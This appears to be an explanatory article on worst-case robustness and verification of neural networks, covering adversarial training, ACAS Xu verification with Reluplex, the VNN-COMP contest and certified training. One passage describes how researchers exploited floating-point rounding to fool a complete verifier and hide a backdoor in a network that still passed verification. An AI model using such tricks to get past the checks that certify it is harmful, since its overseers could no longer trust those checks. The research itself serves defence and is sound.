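# Worst-case robustness of learned systems, 2018 to 2022: certification, distribution shift, causality and safe control

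## What a worst-case guarantee is, and why researchers wanted one by 2018

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. It is robust in the worst case if its performance stays acceptable in every situation within a stated range, including the least favourable one. Machine learning engineers usually measure average performance instead. They fit a model to one sample of data and report its error rate on another sample from the same source. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers in machine learning, statistics, control engineering and formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves systems correct) tried to prove limits on how badly a learned system could behave.

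A system's average performance can be much better than its worst-case performance. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network that correctly classified 99.2% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they changed every pixel by up to 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the network's error, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

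### From the average to the worst case

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM picks the θ with the smallest average loss on the N training examples:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

As Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, point out, this takes the training data as they are and makes no allowance for how the data might vary. The worst-case version adds one operation:

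$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_u}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here 𝒰 is the uncertainty set, the collection of cases the designer wants to cover, and P_u is the data distribution that case u produces. A case may be an altered input, a different population, an intervention or a physical disturbance. The symbol sup denotes the supremum, which equals the maximum when some case attains it. For a fixed θ, the supremum of the expected loss is the model's worst-case risk, and the goal of training is to find the θ that minimizes it. A guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the loss or failure being measured cannot exceed some bound for any case in 𝒰.

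A worst-case guarantee depends on the choice of 𝒰. One use is to guard against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained in a simulator, because real data cost too much, and then has to work in the real world. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) handles this by letting 𝒰 contain every distribution within some distance of the training data. If the distribution met in use lies inside 𝒰, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the expected loss in use. Otherwise there is no guarantee, and the training data may not show which case holds.

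### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Deep learning researchers mostly studied a much smaller uncertainty set, the immediate neighbourhood of a single input. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known example, a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. Other changes are visible but easy to overlook, such as a few stickers on a stop sign. Researchers had known about such inputs since 2013, and by 2017 they had published many attacks and defences, each usually designed to defeat earlier ones.

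Mądry and colleagues gave this literature a common form. For each image x they allow an adversary to add any perturbation δ from a set S, typically all those that change no pixel by more than ε. Training then becomes a saddle-point problem, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximum is inside the expectation because the adversary sees each image before choosing how to alter it. This is still the general formula, with 𝒰 as the set of all rules that assign an allowed perturbation to every example, because the worst rule picks the worst perturbation for each example. The inner problem is to attack a network, and the outer problem is to train one that resists attack.

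Their method, adversarial training, alternates between the two. For each training image the program starts at a random point within the allowed perturbations and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

which moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss and then, through the projection Π, pulls the result back inside the permitted range. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), run uphill. After a few steps (seven, for the colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset) the program updates the network's weights as if the altered image were the training example.

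The support for this method is experimental. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient taken at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer minimisation, but the theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that there might be isolated, far worse perturbations that such attacks would not find.

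On MNIST, the resulting network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. On the harder CIFAR-10, it scored 87.3% on clean images, about eight points below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with normal training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under attacks that changed colour values by up to 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

### Attacks bound the worst case from below, proofs from above

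The figure of 45.8% needs careful reading. An attack produces one particular perturbation, and the loss there cannot be higher than the maximum over all permitted perturbations. It is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. A proof works from the other side and supplies a number B that the maximum cannot exceed:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{attack}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; B(\theta, x, y)$$

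For accuracy, the bounds are reversed. The attack on the CIFAR-10 network shows that its worst-case accuracy on those test images was *at most* 45.8%. It doesn't establish a lower bound, and a stronger attack could in principle reduce that figure to zero.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot similarly argue that finding n inputs that cause failure shows only that there are at least n, while security requires knowing that there are at most n. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

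Mądry and colleagues found an example in the earlier literature of how misleading a weak attack can be. One paper had reported 70% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.7 per pixel. The attack must have been too weak to find the worst case, because anyone allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart.

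Proofs have their own weaknesses. The bound B may be too far above the true value to be useful, and it covers only the specified set S. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that the neighbourhoods used were small and "somewhat arbitrary", and that nobody can list in advance all the natural images around which a classifier should be stable.

### The defences that failed in 2018

This logical point became a practical worry in February 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner released *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. From the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, they examined the nine that were presented, without proof, as able to withstand a white-box attacker, who knows the network and its weights. Such defences are called empirical because the evidence for them is that the attacks tried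 against them failed.

Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. An attack like PGD uses the gradient to find changes to the input that increase the loss, so a defence that makes the gradient useless stops the attack even though the adversarial examples still exist. Some defences did this with operations that have no useful derivative, such as compressing the image. Others randomised the network or its input, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. A few ran the input through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation.

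An attacker can get around each of these tricks. If an operation has no derivative, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A change of variables can avoid the troublesome part of a long computation. With these techniques, the three researchers circumvented six of the seven defences completely and the other one partially, under the same limits on the attacker that each defence's paper had specified.

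One defence transformed ImageNet photographs before classifying them and had a reported accuracy of over 60% under attack, which a later attack reduced to 0%. Another resized and padded each image at random. The original paper reported 32.8% accuracy and called a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over those choices reduced accuracy to 0%. A third defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, but this fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original evaluation had contained a warning sign, because a black-box attack, made without access to the defended network, had done more damage than the white-box attack. That should not happen if the white-box attack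 is working.

This study gives only limited support to the case for proof. Athalye and colleagues left out two accepted defences that came with provable claims, so they did not test proofs. Some empirical defences also survived. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a related method met its more modest claim. Athalye and colleagues mostly recommend better testing, in which researchers state exactly what the attacker may do and design a new attack for each new defence. But they also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method will, and better testing cannot remove that asymmetry. After seven published evaluations had failed in this way, readers had good reason to ask that the next defence come with an argument covering attacks nobody had invented yet.

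### Four older traditions

Researchers who wanted such arguments could build on robust optimisation, which had studied min-max problems for two decades. Mądry and colleagues trace their own formula back further, to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Robust optimisation deals with decisions that depend on numbers nobody knows exactly, such as next year's return on a share. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes a decision-maker who, instead of assigning probabilities to these numbers, demands a solution that satisfies the constraints for every value in a set. Part of the attraction is speed. In the paper's portfolio example with ten assets, 600 robust problems took under ten minutes to solve in total, against about 5.2 hours for eight exact probabilistic ones, and for two of the three uncertainty sets the results were nearly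 as good. The approach had also reached machine learning before deep networks did. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) studied a classifier that separates two classes with a plane, and the penalty on large weights that practitioners add to stop it overfitting. The paper proved that, when no plane separates the training data perfectly, a penalty of c times the size of the weights is exactly equivalent to training against the worst disturbance of the data whose total size is at most c.

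Much of the motivation for robust optimisation came from robust control, which developed after linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controllers failed on realistic problems. By the early 1970s control theorists could compute these controllers, which minimise an expected cost for a system with a known linear model and random noise. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe a simulation study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. The controller was optimal for a model that was slightly wrong. Theorists then asked how much modelling error an LQG controller is guaranteed to tolerate. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed by counterexample that no such margin exists, and the paper's abstract reads, in full, "There are none." Later methods represent modelling error as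 a set of possible errors. By the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop of stable parts remains stable for every error whose gain, multiplied by the gain of the rest of the loop, stays below one. H-infinity control chooses the controller that minimises the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance.

Econometrics supplied an idea about which relations survive a change of circumstances. The statistician Peter Bühlmann credits it to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo: if an outcome depends on its causes through a fixed mechanism, that relation stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. A mere correlation may not. Suppose a model predicts Y from a cause and also from a consequence of Y. Both work well until an intervention sets the consequence to an arbitrary value, at which point any weight the model puts on it turns into error, and a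 strong enough intervention makes the error as large as one likes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the result as an optimisation over environments e, the different settings (countries, say, or periods) in which data arise:

$$\arg\min_{b}\,\max_{e\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[|Y^e - X^e b|^2\big] = \text{causal parameter}$$

The set ℱ contains all environments that neither act directly on Y nor alter the mechanism producing it. Across these environments, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case risk of any linear predictor. However, *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) notes that this kind of invariance fails for the causal parameter when a hidden variable influences both X and Y, which is common in observational data.

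Formal verification brought the strictest notion of proof. In the usual procedure, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry describe it in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property the system should have. The verifier then determines whether the system has the property, normally giving a counterexample if it does not and sometimes a proof if it does. Chip designers use such tools routinely, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel checked mathematically against its specification. The procedure is hard to apply to learned systems. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells pedestrians from other objects, and doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic.

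A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property in its class. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes fails to confirm a true property, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. A *certificate* is a computed quantity that establishes a guarantee for one model, input or controller, such as a radius around an image within which the classifier's label provably stays the same.

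Soundness was hard to keep as networks grew. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the first verifier for neural networks, published in 2010, handled a single hidden layer and was demonstrated only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A 2016 system could handle networks large enough to classify ImageNet photographs, but it assumed that only some of the units mattered for each input, so it could miss adversarial examples that relied on the other units.

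## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a small collision-avoidance network

In 2017, researchers at Stanford University verified networks with 300 hidden units for an aviation task, far more units than earlier verifiers had handled without simplifying assumptions.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, meaning the aircraft can keep its course; a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second); or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

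Developers first stored the right advisory for each situation in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified avionics hardware, so they trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as input, has 300 hidden units across six layers, and scores every advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

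Using a network saved memory but created a problem for certification. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, and no number of simulations can test them all. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that the network could not give certain wrong advisories for any input in a given range.

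### From a requirement to inequalities

They wrote down ten properties. The third one says that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the situation is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

where ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and the two speeds are in feet per second. A relative heading of 3.10 is just short of half a turn, so the aircraft are meeting almost head-on. Together with the upper limits on speed and heading, these inequalities define the uncertainty set.

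The verifier then looks for a violation, which is an input in this set for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score:

$$s_{\text{COC}} \le s_i \quad \text{for each of the other four advisories } i$$

If no input satisfies all the inequalities, the property holds for every one of the infinitely many situations in the set. If the verifier finds such an input, engineers can run the network on it and observe the failure.

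### How Reluplex works

Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It has two linear phases: active (z ≥ 0), where the output equals z, and inactive (z ≤ 0), where the output is zero. Fixing the phase of every unit would reduce the network to linear equations, and the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, could then search for a violation efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

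Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") delays choosing phases for as long as possible. The simplex method starts from an assignment of values that may violate some of the bounds, and fixes the violations one at a time. Katz and colleagues extended this approach to the ReLU units. They represent each unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allow the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

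A toy network adapted from the paper illustrates the procedure. It has one input x and two hidden units, which receive x and −x, and its output is the sum of their outputs. The problem is to determine whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. The solver sets every variable to 0. The output is now too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output no longer equals the sum of the two units' outputs. The solver raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
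3. That unit now has input 0 and output 0.5, which no ReLU would produce. The solver raises its input to 0.5.
4. The unit's input should equal x, so the solver sets x to 0.5 as well. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.

Every constraint now holds, and the solver returns x = 0.5 without having chosen a phase for either unit.

On harder problems, when the solver has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each phase of the unit, and solves both. Between repairs, it uses the equations to tighten the bounds on each variable. If the bounds show that a unit's input is positive throughout the current case, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds had often fixed the phases of all the others. Each network has 300 units, but the maximum depth of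 nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69.

This doesn't remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. Their proof turns any instance of one such problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, a list of three conditions, contains at least one that is met. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for conditions that are met and 0 otherwise, a single ReLU unit can check a clause:

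$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

This equals 1 if any condition is met and 0 if none is. Adding up y over n clauses gives n exactly when the assignment satisfies them all, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT fast. (A further set of units keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

### What the solver proved

Reluplex finished each of eight simple test queries in at most 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three within the four-hour limit, and four general-purpose logic solvers each solved at most two.

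The ten real properties took much longer. Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours in total. Reluplex took about 110 hours to check another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, on 41 networks, and timed out on the other four. A property that concerned just one network took 50 hours. Across all ten properties, Reluplex was run on 171 pairs of a network and a property. It proved the property for 130 pairs, refuted it for 36 and timed out on five.

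One of the refutations exposed a real fault. If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should repeat that advisory or advise "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

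The other 35 refutations all concerned the second property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The researchers later decided that the violations were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification. A verifier can expose a faulty specification if the network violates it, but not if the specification is too weak and the network satisfies it.

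### Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

Reluplex had a rival in mixed-integer programming, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that the input z of a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y then satisfies

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le z - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

Setting a to 1 forces the unit into its active phase, and setting it to 0 forces it into the inactive one. In the comparison above, Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi a looser version, with one very large constant in place of l and u. Gurobi did well until it had to split cases, and then it timed out. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made the approach practical by first computing tight bounds for each unit. Tight bounds reduce the solver's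 search space, and a unit whose bounds have the same sign needs no whole-number variable.

Later verifiers concentrated on computing such bounds quickly. The tool alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a team from several American universities, combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound, a general method that splits a problem into cases and discards each case as soon as a bound settles it. For a unit that could be in either phase, the tool encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

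$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Let m(x) be the margin by which a property holds at input x, for instance the difference between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives a linear function that is never above m. If the permitted inputs are all those within ε of x₀ in every coordinate, the minimum of that function has a simple formula:

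$$m(x) \;\ge\; w^{\top}x_0 + c - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into two cases, in each of which a chosen unit is exactly linear. This makes the enclosure tighter, and the tool computes the bounds again for each case. Similar bounds can be used during training, as the next section explains.

The Greek letters in the name stand for two refinements. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the tool can tune the slopes by gradient ascent, and poor tuning makes the bounds looser but never unsound. The β variables carry the constraints from each split into the bound calculation. The tool runs on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once. Because a ReLU network has finitely many units, enough splits would in principle settle any property, so the method remains complete.

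### The competition

Researchers could not compare these tools fairly while each group used its own networks, file formats and computers. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) was set up in 2020 to provide a common test. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the organisers introduced standard hardware and shared formats for networks and properties in 2021. In 2022 they added a format for counterexamples and began installing and running every tool automatically.

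The networks also grew, from about 13,000 parameters in an ACAS Xu network to 138 million in VGGNet-16, an image classifier used in a benchmark introduced at the 2022 contest, though some of that benchmark's properties allow changes to only a single pixel.

Scoring strongly discourages guessing. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

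Seven tools made the final ranking in 2025. Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points on the 16 main benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4). CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox followed. Three tools, including the winner, solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a limit of about two minutes for each. Results elsewhere were more mixed, as a selection from Kaulen and colleagues' results shows:

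| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 185 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 83 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 86 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 103 of 200 |
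| VGGNet-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

These figures are not success rates on typical images, because some benchmarks, including those for vision transformers and CIFAR-100, exclude images that simple bounds could already settle. Still, the number of parameters is clearly a poor guide to difficulty, and the number of units that could be in either phase matters more. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network as an equivalent one in which more units can change phase. The winner solved only 78% of its problems.

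The 2026 contest had 13 ranked tools and 24 main benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that alpha-beta-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

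Computing time still limits even the winner. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems, using image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. In 5% of the problems, it could neither prove nor disprove robustness within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

Proofs like these usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Even the order in which numbers are added can change the result. A proof that is correct on paper can therefore fail because of rounding in the network's calculations or in the verifier's.

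Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but their program used floating point because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged from the start that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

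Others showed that an adversary could exploit the gap. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images for which a complete verifier had declared the network robust, then changed the network's answer with a perturbation inside the certified range. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed networks in which rounding made the verifier miss part of the computation. This let them hide a backdoor, a trigger that changes a network's behaviour, in a network that still passed verification. A very small random change to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected other attacks of this kind to be possible.

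The competition has run into the same trouble without any adversary. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth, and based the ranking on the strict version. The choice mattered on SoundnessBench, whose designers had hidden a counterexample in every problem, so any claimed proof had to be false. Under strict scoring, CORA still earned points for 18 such proofs and NeuralSAT for 12. With the tolerance, CORA's wrong answers across the main benchmarks rose by the same 18, from 2 to 20, and NeuralSAT's by the same 12, from 5 to 17.

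Under the organisers' new rule for 2026, a counterexample counts against a rival's proof only if its input meets the specification exactly and the network's output, computed with one fixed piece of software, breaks the property without any tolerance. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes verdicts reproducible, but an input very close to the boundary could still get a different verdict on another system.

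One response is to make the verifier account for rounding, usually by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that errors can only make the bounds looser. PyRAT's developers, at the French research institute CEA-List, say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't say the same for graphics processors, and they entered the 2026 contest on a machine that had one, so the claim may not cover all of PyRAT's results there. Another response is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and the organisers of VNN-COMP still describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

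Ordinary programming mistakes may be the larger danger for a network that nobody has tampered with. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 955 for a new tool, Agate, whose author traced part of its poor result to a late bug. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one, and PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. A clean record is encouraging, but it is still evidence from testing, and verification was supposed to provide stronger assurance than that. An engineer relying on one of these tools has good reason to run a second one and to require that a property hold by a margin much larger than any plausible rounding error.

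### From the network to the aircraft

A correct proof about an ACAS Xu network would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions. In the head-on property, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they close the distance in less than a second. The network provably advises a turn, but turning at 3 degrees per second could hardly help in that time. Safety depends on the advice given much earlier and on how the aircraft responds to it.

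Each proof also covers only a single advisory from a single network. In flight, an advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next inputs. It also helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. The system is therefore a closed loop, in which the controller's outputs affect its later inputs. A sequence of advisories could lead to a collision even if each one satisfied all ten properties. The proofs also assume that the sensor readings are correct, and they leave out the intruder's next manoeuvre and any delay in the aircraft's response.

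Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart. To verify that it does, they proposed combining their method with earlier work that had identified situations in which a version of the lookup table could not lead to a collision. VNN-COMP mostly tests networks in isolation too. A separate contest, ARCH-COMP, has a category for physical systems that contain neural networks, and in its 2026 report Sasaki and colleagues describe the two competitions as complementary for this reason. Verifying a whole feedback loop requires a model of the aircraft and its sensors as well as the network. Researchers later studied this problem in detail on an aircraft taxiing system called TaxiNet.

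## MNIST and CIFAR-10: training networks so that their robustness can be proved

The verifiers in the previous section try to prove properties of a network that has already been trained. This often fails with image classifiers, because altering hundreds of pixels at once can switch the phase of many units. From late 2017, several research groups turned instead to certified training. At every training step, they computed a quick upper bound on the worst-case loss and adjusted the weights to lower it, so that a simple proof could establish the finished network's robustness.

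For every test image, the property to prove is that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the label the network assigns. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The remaining share is its certified error, which is an upper bound on the error rate under any attack within that limit. A failed attack does not provide such a bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 steps of the PGD attack from ten random starting points, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. An exhaustive search within the same limit found a change that made the network classify the digit as a two.

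### Why ordinary networks give useless bounds

The permitted changes to an image produce a set of possible output scores, and the ReLU units make the shape of this set complicated. A convex relaxation encloses the set in a larger, convex shape (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), which is much easier to search. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the larger shape, the network classifies the image correctly under every permitted change. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the points where another label scores higher may be ones that no permitted change can produce.

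The simplest enclosure is an interval for each unit. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, which feeds x to two separate hidden units and subtracts one output from the other:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The true value is always 0. But interval arithmetic uses only the range of each unit's output, [0, 1], and ignores that both units receive the same x. Its bound on the difference is therefore [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

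If the two outputs have weights a and −a, the function is still 0 for every a, but the interval bound becomes [−a, a] for positive a. The ordinary training loss depends only on the function's values, so it doesn't discourage a large a. Adding the width of the bound to the loss makes gradient descent shrink a towards 0, where the bound is exact. Certified training exploits the fact that the bound depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

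In deeper networks, the errors in interval bounds build up from layer to layer. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives the example of a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. Under a small perturbation, one of its outputs actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85, but interval bounds put it between −11.68 and 13.47.

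### Tracking the dependence on x

The straight-line bounds from the previous section do better here, because they keep a linear function of x for each unit instead of two numbers. Between −1 and 1, two parallel lines enclose the ReLU:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Replacing the first unit with its upper line and the second with its lower line bounds f from above. The terms in x cancel, leaving ½. The same steps for the lower bound give −½, so the enclosure shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−½, ½].

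The result depends on the slope of the lower line. CROWN, the 2018 method that the competition-winning verifier builds on, picks a slope of 0 or 1 for each unit, whichever encloses the smaller area. In this example the two areas are equal, and either slope gives [−1, 1] again. Tuning the slope, as the later verifier does, recovers ½. No slope does better, because the method still encloses each unit separately. Splitting the problem at x = 0, as complete verifiers do, makes both units linear in each half and gives exactly 0.

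### Linear programming and its dual

A bound used in training must be quick to compute and differentiable with respect to the network's parameters, as Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) explain in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. It should also be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound, as Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, so the optimiser may be drawn to parameters where the bound is loose and underestimates the loss. A loose upper bound overestimates the loss, so the optimiser tends to avoid parameters where the bound is loose.

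Wong and Kolter obtained such a bound from linear programming. For each unit that could be in either phase, they replaced the ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains it, a triangle. Two of its sides follow the ReLU itself, and the third is the upper line that alpha-beta-CROWN also uses, drawn between the limits l < 0 and u > 0 on the unit's input. With every ReLU relaxed in this way, finding the smallest margin between the right label and a given wrong one is a linear program. It has a variable for every unit, and solving one for each image and each wrong label would be far too slow. But every linear program has a dual, a second optimisation problem in which *any* permitted solution gives a valid bound on the first. Wong and Kolter showed that one can find a permitted dual solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. The resulting lower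 bound on the margin is

$$J = -\sum_{i}\nu_{i+1}^{\top}b_i \;-\; x^{\top}\hat\nu_1 \;-\; \epsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1 \;+\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}_i} l_{ij}\,[\nu_{ij}]_+$$

where the b's are the network's biases and the ν's are the values that the backward pass produces. The first two terms give the margin at the original image in a linearised version of the network. The third subtracts the most that a perturbation of size ε can take away. The last sum runs over the units that could be in either phase, with [ν]₊ meaning ν if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Because l is negative for those units, each can only lower the bound. If J is positive for every wrong label, the image has its certificate.

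Training on this bound penalises the third and fourth terms, which left the network with sparse filters, some of them entirely zero, and few units that could still change phase. The network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, about 4,800 hidden units in all. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, its certified error was 5.82% and its error under PGD was 4.11%, so its true worst-case error lay between those figures. Its error on unaltered images was 1.80%. After ordinary training, the same architecture had an error of 1.07% on unaltered images and 81.68% under PGD, and its certified error was an uninformative 100%.

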